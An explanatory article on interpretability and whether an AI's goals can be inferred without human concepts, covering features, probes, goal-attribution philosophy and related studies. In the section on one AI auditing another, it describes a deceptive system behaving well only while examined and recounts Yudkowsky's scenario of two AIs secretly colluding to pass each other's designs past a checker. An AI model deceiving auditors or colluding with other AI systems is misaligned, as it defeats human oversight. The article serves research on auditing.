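# Whether Inferring an AI's Goals Requires Translating Its Computation into Human Concepts

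## Background: how people read a neural network, and why an AI might read it differently

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Training adjusts billions of these numbers automatically until the outputs score well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares this process to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. Researchers usually end up describing what they find in ordinary language. For example, they may report that one component responds to scam emails and another to text in French. Many hope to learn in this way what goals an AI system has, and above all whether it has goals its makers did not intend. Translating the numbers into human concepts may be necessary for any reader who wants to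 find out a system's goals, or only for human readers, and the difference starts to matter in practice once the reader is an AI.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. The network processes a sentence in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text (roughly, for each word). Different sentences produce different activations, even though the weights stay the same.

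A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that the network uses as a unit, whether or not people have a name for it. For example, suppose that activations have three entries (those of real models have thousands) and that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) corresponds to text in French. To measure how much of the feature an activation contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. The activation (3, 4, 1) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. The activation (4, −3, 1) gives 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, so the feature is absent, even though the first entry is larger than before. The 1 in the last place might belong to another feature, such as a formal tone, with the direction (0, 0, 1). The first activation is then the sum of its features, each multiplied by its strength: 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 1).

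In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if its activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where features f₁, f₂ and so on have strengths x₁, x₂ and directions W₁, W₂. They found "feature" hard to define. Researchers first used the word for properties of the input that they recognised when they looked at what a unit responded to, such as curves or dog heads. The definition Elhage and colleagues had in mind while writing doesn't mention human understanding. It was roughly that a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to.

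In this literature, a neuron is a single entry of an activation vector in a part of the network that applies a simple operation to each entry separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the operation acts on each entry separately, it makes sense to ask what one entry does. In some other parts of the network, the individual entries have no special standing, because an engineer could multiply the vector by an invertible matrix M, build the inverse of M into the next set of weights, and get a network that behaves identically.

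### Superposition and the tools built around it

A list of three numbers has room for only three directions at right angles to each other, but Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than their activations have entries. They trained a toy network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones in directions no longer at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. For example, if five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, activating one feature at strength 1 produces false readings of about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the two on the far side. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying the ReLU, which sets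 negative values to zero, removes all four false readings and leaves the true feature at a weakened 0.69. If several features are active together, the false readings add up and this method fails, so superposition is useful only for features that are seldom active.

Researchers disagree about how far large language models do this. Amodei recalls that when his colleagues at Anthropic first looked inside language models, most neurons seemed to be an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, and superposition became the standard explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, though he grants that the figure depends on what counts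 as "one thing". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons make as sparse a set of units as the learned features meant to replace them.

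The replies concern scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each must keep per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its prediction error from rising more than 2.9 percent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A reader of the larger model therefore has about twenty times as many active neurons to account for, even if each one is easy to interpret. The disagreement matters here mainly because it determines whether a reader should start from neurons or from learned features, neither of which come with labels.

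Sparse autoencoders are the best-known way of obtaining learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many nonzero entries, so each direction tends to represent something that recurs in the data, without anyone specifying what to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Amodei says the method found over 30 million features, and he suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

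To build a linear probe, the researcher starts by picking a property, then collects activations from inputs with and without it and trains a simple classifier to separate them. The classifier consists of a direction w and an offset b, and it labels the property as present when the reading along w, plus b, is above zero. In the toy example, w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −2 would give 3 for the French activation and −2 for the other. If the probe also succeeds on activations it was not trained on, the property is decodable, but this does not show that the network uses it. A probe can find only what someone thought to label. Labels do improve accuracy, however. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful text usually did better than neurons that Shone and Dunlap picked out as detectors without training on any such examples.

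### How a component gets its name

People usually find a component, look at what activates it, name it, and test that name by intervening. In a well-known case published in May 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and named the feature after the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily replied that it had none. Anthropic reports that when the researchers amplified the feature, the model answered that it was the bridge, and brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.

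Turning a feature up means adding more of its direction. In the toy network, adding ten more units of the French direction changes (3, 4, 1) to (9, 12, 1) and raises the reading from 5 to 15. If the output then switches to French, that is evidence that the feature's name is right.

With a sparse autoencoder, human concepts enter when someone names a feature. The researcher has a direction and the texts that activate it, and someone must decide what those texts have in common. The name also determines which change in behaviour counts as a success when the feature is tested. A researcher who had called the feature "famous landmarks" would have looked for talk of the Eiffel Tower too. With a linear probe, human concepts enter at the start, through the labels.

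Names can mislead even when the evidence behind them is sound. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an open Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John, so someone who names the neuron from its inputs will choose a different name from someone who names it from its effects. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) worry in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that when researchers label a unit "sentiment" because it roughly tracks whether a review is favourable, the familiar word hides how the machine's category differs from the human one.

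A worse possibility is that the network contains nothing for the name to describe. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Without a statistical correction, the researchers found brain regions that seemed to predict emotions. Méloux and colleagues surveyed the AI literature and found similar artefacts. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can all produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They conclude that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives, which is more demanding than checking that a name seems to fit.

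AI systems now do much of this work, though not necessarily differently from people. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran experiments on the neurons of an open model and wrote a short English description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. But the agents were doing the human annotator's job, and they still passed their findings to the second model in English. A machine reader, meaning an AI system or trained program that takes another network's activations or weights as input and draws conclusions about it, could in principle pass on the direction itself, as a list of numbers. Whether that would help depends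 partly on how unfamiliar the network's concepts are to people.

### When one AI has to trust another

Suppose a company uses one AI system to audit the next before release, or two systems with different owners must decide whether to rely on each other. The obvious method is to watch behaviour, but a system capable of deception can behave well for as long as the examination lasts. Amodei compares this method to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and gives this as one reason for inspecting activations directly.

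Weights could reveal more than activations do, because an activation is evidence about one input, whereas the weights are at work on every input, including a rare trigger that no examiner thought to try. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambition of reading a network like a computer program, and an obstacle to it. If features share a small space, the weights can imply strong connections between features that never occur together in practice, so a reader may see machinery that does nothing useful. There has been some progress on a narrower task, in which the auditor also has an earlier version of the same model. Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that compare each neuron before and after further training, and these find deliberately planted behaviours from the weights.

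*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is an early source for the idea that AIs might manage such inspections where people cannot. It lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in disaster, and two of its claims bear on the question. The first is that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. Yudkowsky holds that even someone who could see past the numbers would very likely find "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking".

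He also argues that sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about probabilities over what that code might be. On his account, humans could not take part because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs of another that secretly wants staples. The designer commits itself to sharing the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, and the checker verifies the commitment. The designer never needs to work out that the checker wants paperclips.

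Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support either claim, and the model he names is GPT-3, from 2020. The claims are also independent of each other. A person might lack the speed or memory to follow a superintelligence's code even if every concept in it were familiar, and one AI might find another's concepts as strange as a human would.

### Three versions of the question

"Must a reader translate the computation into human concepts?" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

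The words version asks whether a reader must state a system's goal in human language. Natural language autoencoders are relevant because they test how much of an activation's information text can preserve. They are pairs of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a statement in words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing vocabulary may be enough to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome, and they propose coining new words.

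The human-concepts version of the question is whether the reader must use concepts that a person has or can learn, named or not. This differs from the question about words, as an example from chess shows. Hewitt and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level, and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. The concepts were foreign to human chess, yet people could learn them. Other concepts may be further from human understanding. People have yet to understand the general idea, if there was one, behind the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

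The reader's-concepts version of the question is whether any reader, human or machine, must translate what it finds into its own ontology, the things and properties it uses to represent the world. This is the same as the human-concepts version if the reader is human, but it is a separate question for a machine reader, because the machine's ontology may differ from both ours and that of the network it is reading.

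Answering one version of the question does not settle the others. Even if nobody needs words to infer a goal, a reader might still need concepts that humans can learn, just as the grandmasters could learn a pattern that had no name. If an AI auditor reached correct verdicts using features that no person could learn, it might still have had to convert them into its own features first. And if someone proved that every reader must make that conversion, it would not follow that a machine reader must use human concepts.

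## What counts as inferring a goal

Whether inferring an AI's goal requires human concepts depends on what the inference has to produce. Suppose a company lets an AI agent order its supplies and wants to know the agent's goal before giving it a larger budget. The company might want a prediction of what the agent will do, a verdict on whether to trust it with the money, a ranking of outcomes by how much the agent favours them, or a description of what the agent is trying to achieve.

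### Four possible outputs

The company could predict the agent's choices without translating its computation into human concepts. It could copy the agent's weights, give the copy tomorrow's price list and see which supplier it picks. If the agent's choices involve no randomness, the copy will always pick the same supplier as the agent, though the company won't learn why. But this only predicts the agent's choices in situations someone thinks to try.

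A verdict can be a single bit, such as whether to raise the budget. A classifier trained on the activations of trustworthy and untrustworthy agents could output that bit without anyone stating a goal. But someone must first have decided which training examples counted as trustworthy, so the verdict depends on a human concept even though the output doesn't include it.

A ranking is usually formalised as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. Doubling every number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the order. A ranking doesn't require words, but it does require a list of things to rank, and that list already divides the world into categories. If the entries are "cheap but late" and "expensive but on time", the ranking can't represent an agent's preference for a particular supplier. The entries could also be the network's own features,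 but a reader with a different ontology would then have to match those features to its own concepts.

Any description of a goal, such as "it buys from whoever is cheapest, even if the goods arrive late", has to use concepts, so the only open question for this kind of output is whose concepts they must be. One advantage of a description over a copy of the network is that someone who has never seen the weights can apply it to a new situation.

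Whether a ranking or a description can be correct, and what would make it correct, depends on what a goal is.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it has been exposed to, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

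Dennett argues that if this last strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires. An obvious objection is that the strategy seems to work on everything. For example, someone could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everybody already knew it would stay put and could choose the beliefs to fit. The strategy does improve prediction for a chess player, because it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

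The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict people's behavior from physics alone. They could work out the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance while seeing only particles, not brokers or buildings. It would then seem that people have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of less capable observers.

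Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone and vibrations of the vocal cords. They have still missed a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, including other people's, would have had the same effect on the market.

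In a second example, a Martian and a human both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home with his boss. Both predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The human infers this from the conversation, while the Martian has to calculate, among many other things, the car's braking at a junction five miles away, without which it would have crashed. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing about beliefs and desires.

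An AI that simulated another AI number by number would be in the Martians' position. It could produce the first output, prediction, perfectly, but complete access to the other system's workings would not by itself give it a ranking or a description. Dennett adds that the Martians must have some concept of belief and desire, because beings that observe, predict and communicate must view themselves as having both. If Dennett is right, a sufficiently capable AI studying another would have the general concept of a goal whether or not it learned that concept from people, though the particular goals it found might still be foreign to us.

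Dennett (1991) makes the claim about objectivity more precise in *Real Patterns*. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might therefore notice real patterns that people overlook. Dennett illustrates a hidden pattern with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells can run a chess program. Every cell is visible, but only an observer who guesses that the arrangement is playing chess can predict its next move without calculating the states of a few trillion cells.

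Realists about goals reply that a goal is a mechanism inside the system, and that the pattern in behaviour is its effect. Dennett takes the philosopher Jerry Fodor as the strongest defender of this view. On Fodor's account, beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought", and other people observe this inner pattern only imperfectly because errors obscure it. In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of this account to be correct, but he insisted that it was a separate empirical claim. We can be sure that the pattern in behaviour exists without knowing whether a matching pattern in the head produces it. By 1991 he was defending an alternative, on which orderly behaviour could be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which resembles the belief or desire we attribute.

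The disagreement affects anyone auditing a system. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, and each accepts a certain rate of error. They may still disagree about whether she will kill herself, and whoever turns out to be wrong can dismiss the case as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. This is troubling for a safety auditor, since the rare grave case may be the only one that matters. Dennett grants that a closer look at the details would favour one prediction over the other, but the observer would then have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. An auditor who can read a network's activations can take this closer look.

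Dennett's critics have also looked for a middle position. Millhouse (2021) proposes judging whether a physical system has a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the system faithfully as having it. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. By this test, an attributed goal would be suspect if connecting it to the network's activations took a huge table of special cases.

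### An agent that always picks tea

The intentional stance starts by assuming that the agent is rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

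Take an agent that always picks tea over coffee. At least three combinations of reward and planner produce this choice:

| Interpretation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants tea | 1 | 0 | Pick the highest reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational, wants coffee | −1 | 0 | Pick the lowest reward | Tea |
| Fixed rule, wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Pick tea whatever the rewards | Tea |

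Further observation would not settle the matter. Suppose the agent also picks coffee over water. A rational agent could have rewards of 1 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0 for water. An anti-rational agent could have −1, −0.5 and 0, and the fixed rule gets longer. However many drinks the observer adds, reversing the sign of every reward and replacing "highest" with "lowest" leaves every choice unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so there is nothing left to observe. The difficulty comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. If an observer knows that an agent chooses optimally, watching it in enough different environments reveals its reward function, apart from the choice of scale.

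When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and they show that this preference doesn't help here. Suppose the shortest program that produces a planner and reward fitting the agent's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward, which takes, say, 50 bits, gives a program for the behaviour itself. Another 50 bits turn that into a fixed rule with a reward of zero for everything. The fixed-rule interpretation is therefore at most 100 bits longer than the simplest interpretation of any kind. The anti-rational interpretation needs little more than two extra minus signs.

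The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct interpretation had a one-character name, but they would need to know that interpretation first.

For people, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue, without a proof, that a sensible account of a person's wants is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it must record the person's biases in detail. For instance, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument may not apply to an AI that is very good at a simple task, since its sensible interpretation could be as short as any other. Even then, simplicity would not be a useful way to choose between interpretations, because the one with the signs reversed always has nearly the same length as the sensible one.

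The ambiguity doesn't affect all four outputs equally. All three interpretations predict tea, so an observer who wants only a prediction can ignore the difference, at least while the agent stays the same. If further training corrected the anti-rational agent's planner and left its rewards alone, that agent would start choosing coffee. The ranking already differs, since tea comes first under one interpretation, coffee comes first under another, and the third has no order at all. A host who has to serve this agent one drink and tosses a coin to decide loses on average half of what is at stake, whether the agent wants tea or coffee. No other policy guarantees a better result. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general theorem, which shows that whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

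People nevertheless judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these "normative assumptions" from observation. Dennett's rule that an observer should attribute the desires a system ought to have is one such assumption. An observer who follows it picks the first row of the table by assuming the agent is rational, without any extra evidence about the agent.

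Experiments with language models raise similar doubts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate small mazes to a goal square. In one version they added a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs but picked up the useless key in 17 percent of them, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The model might place some value on keys, wrongly expect to need one, or be repeating a habit from text about games, and these counts are consistent with all three explanations. Arghal and colleagues also point out that when an agent fails consistently, it may lack the ability rather than the goal. They conclude that researchers need to examine the inside of the system as well as its behaviour.

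### What looking inside can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which inspecting an agent's procedure does help identify its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and think, from his confident manner, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read her procedure, we would see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half.

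They add the condition that the labels in the procedure must mean what they seem to mean. If the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second version were really the chance of losing, someone who wanted the money would also call when it was below a half. A neural network doesn't come with labels, so the researcher has to establish what each number stands for.

The tea agent shows how far intervention can go towards this. Suppose a researcher finds two numbers inside it, one associated with each drink, and can change them. If changing them never affects the choice, the agent is not using them, as the fixed-rule interpretation implies. If the agent switches to coffee when the coffee number goes up, it is picking the highest number. If it switches when the coffee number goes down, it is picking the lowest. The researcher could not have separated these possibilities by observation alone.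 But an agent that picks the lowest number could be anti-rationally minimising value or rationally minimising cost, and the mechanism is identical in both cases. The researcher would have to decide whether the number represents value or cost, perhaps from how the rest of the network uses it. If that doesn't settle the question, the researcher can settle it only by assuming that the agent is rational.

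The best-documented attempt to find something like a goal inside a small network is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). It examined whether an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error had learned to plan, even though its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of its moves. In the version studied, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps.

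Bush and colleagues started by guessing two concepts that such an agent might use. The first is whether the agent will step onto a given square again and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. The value of each concept is one of the four directions or "never". The researchers then used 3,000 games to train linear probes to read these values off the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for each square, and tested the probes on another 1,000 games.

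Most squares take the value "never", so a probe could score well by always predicting "never", and the informative results are those for the four directions. Bush and colleagues report these as F1 scores, which combine how many of a probe's positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds, where 1 is perfect. For box pushes, probes on the middle of the network's three layers scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Probes given only the contents of the square scored zero for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When both kinds of probe also received the eight neighbouring squares, the probes on the network scored about 0.93 to 0.94 and the others 0.40 to 0.42. The probes could therefore decode information about future pushes from the network in a form that wasn't available from the board near the square.

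The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes change as the network computes. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its path, then switched to a longer route that worked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a game, its decoded plans became more accurate.

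To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 the agent had to choose its own path, and in the other 200 it had to choose a path for a box. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction that pointed along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, interventions succeeded in 98.8 percent of cases for the agent's own path and 80.6 percent for the box's, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random directions of similar size. The weakest result was for boxes in the first layer, at 56.2 percent compared with 31.5 percent for random directions.

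The realist has a good case for this network. When an observer says that the agent plans to push a box to the left, an internal state corresponds to that statement, and changing the state changes what the agent does. But a plan is not yet a goal, and the probes recovered the agent's routes rather than its reasons for taking them. The researchers knew from the start that the agent had been rewarded for solving Sokoban. An agent that valued boxes on targets for their own sake would presumably plan the same routes as one that valued them only as a way to complete the level.

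The probes also depended on concepts that people chose. Bush and colleagues reasoned that an agent would probably plan square by square, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours. They also knew that this network's layout keeps a separate position for each square. They tested some alternatives, but their probes, like any others, could have missed a plan made using concepts that nobody had proposed.

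In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how a Sokoban network works, down to its weights. They found that it stores future moves in particular channels, each of which holds a number for every square. Its weights extend each path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. This account is much closer to the network's own units than a trained probe is, but it still describes those units as paths, boxes and obstacles.

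Arghal and colleagues got less clear results from a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They could decode a coarse map of the maze from its activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, but the model did not encode the map linearly. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the map. After the model had written out its reasoning, its activations held less information about the map and more about the next move, so what can be decoded depends on when the activations are read.

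A machine reader could in principle follow the Sokoban procedure using categories no person had proposed, since it can add a direction to an activation without naming the direction. It would still need a way to tell whether an intervention had worked. Bush and colleagues did this by checking whether the agent took a longer route, which is a human description of its behavior.

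## The argument that human concepts limit interpretation, and how foreign AI concepts are

A researcher looking for something that people can't recognise would have no check like the longer route in Sokoban. This worry leads to an argument that human concepts are what limits interpretability. It has four premises:

1. Neural networks use concepts that people lack.
2. A human reader can use only what someone has translated into human concepts.
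3. The translation loses information that matters for inferring goals.
4. A machine reader does not need the translation.

If all four premises hold, a machine reader could infer goals from information that no human reader can use. But premise 3 could be true and premise 1 false, because a short description might leave out something important even if people had every concept a network uses. The section "What is lost when activations are translated into words" tests premise 3. "Machine readers that skip the verbal description" tests premise 4, which fits the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's remark that sparse features are useful because people can inspect them.

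Premise 1 could mean either that people do not yet have some of a network's concepts or that they could never learn them. The argument is much stronger if people could never learn them, but most of the evidence concerns concepts that people don't have yet.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues defend premise 1 at length, but they adopt it as a starting point and do not try to prove it. They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and expect that even the shared concepts would differ on careful inspection.

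They consider the objection that the two sets of concepts will merge as models improve. They reply that a system which outperforms people will have more concepts that people lack. They also point out that nobody can explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer drastically. This second reply is weaker, because the change may come from a fault in the network and not from any concept.

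Hewitt and colleagues explain why they want new words, when long descriptions might do, by imagining a language without the word "house". Its speakers could describe a house whenever they needed to mention one, but they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The example supports using short labels, but it doesn't show that machine concepts are impossible to describe.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later put the idea of new words into practice in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added one new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. They trained only the new word's embedding and kept the rest of the model fixed. The training prompts ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap,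 and the answers that followed all shared some property.

They did this for seven properties: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, overuse of the word "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers. Each new word's score was the share of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples that it closed. For example, ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to about 22 would score 50 percent. On 100 new questions, the seven words scored 92 percent on average. The word for long answers scored lowest, at 36 percent.

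The researchers then asked the model what each new word meant. To check a description, they replaced the word with it in the prompt and measured the effect. Long descriptions, which a larger model summarised from the answers to twelve questions, scored 83 percent on average. The description of the word for wrong answers scored 127 percent, compared with 103 percent for the word itself. Ordinary English therefore expressed most of what these words meant to the model. But people had chosen all seven properties, so the experiment can't show that English would work as well for a property nobody had thought of.

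Single-word synonyms did worse, and some were strange. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues assumed this was a mistake until they asked for "a lack answer" and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they look odd or unrelated to people but have a consistent effect on a model. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone, so in that respect "lack" described the new word better than the researchers' own phrase did.

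The main experiments produced more synonyms of varying strangeness:

| Synonym put in the prompt | Property of the training answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| statement | Single sentence | 86% |
| text | Single sentence | 60% |
| record | Single sentence | 0% |
| identical | Short | 57% |
| nonfunctional | Refusal | 44% |
| unrivaled | Flattery | 25% |
| tiny | Wrong | 24% |

The set-up may explain some of the odd choices. Before training, the researchers gave each new word the embedding of an existing one, "accurate" for the three length properties and "single" for the other four. The model's synonyms for the short-answer word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word that produced extra uses of "like", they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Each list consists of the starting word and its synonyms. But the set-up doesn't explain why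 "identical" shortens an answer, and it doesn't account for "lack" at all.

Even so, a short answer is a familiar concept. The word "lack" and the behaviour are both ordinary, and only the link between them is foreign. That link shows the risk of taking a model's description of itself at face value, since its words may not have their usual effect, but it isn't evidence that the model has a concept that people don't have.

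In a further experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. People can define this property, but someone comparing two answers would have no obvious way to tell which one has it. Gemma produced such an answer 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. A small model can evidently pick up a regularity that people would struggle to see. Whether it could also explain that regularity is a separate question, and according to the blog post, nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned.

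### Why different minds might share concepts

AlphaZero is a useful test of premise 1 because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself and was never rewarded for resembling a human player. If machines tend to develop foreign concepts, it should have many. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its activations. A method that used no labels also found several patterns that people could interpret.

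The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, would explain this. The hypothesis is that many kinds of minds in the same environment will tend to arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the environment makes some concepts more useful than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related theorem about when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's.

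The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observed things but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose a factory dyes both gloves of every pair the same colour, and each glove then picks up its own random scratches. The colour meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once someone knows the colour, examining the left glove reveals nothing more about the right one. The second, redundancy, is that either glove alone shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

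Suppose Alice thinks in terms of colours and Bob in terms of dye batches. Bob's batches must account for everything the two gloves have in common, including their colour, so the batch determines the colour. The same reasoning works for any variable Bob might use that meets the mediation condition, so Alice can be certain that a translation from Bob's concept to hers exists.

Now suppose Alice's concept is the colour together with the scratches on the left glove. This concept still satisfies mediation, but Bob's dye batch doesn't determine the scratches, so the guarantee fails. Wentworth and Lorell show that only natural latents come with the guarantee. Bob can use a complete description of either glove as his variable, so for Alice's concept to be recoverable from whatever he uses, it must be recoverable from each glove alone, which is the redundancy condition.

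Real cases rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but if the conditions nearly hold, Bob's variable still nearly determines Alice's. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a more practical example, because every sizeable chunk of the gas has the same temperature and the chunks' detailed states are otherwise independent.

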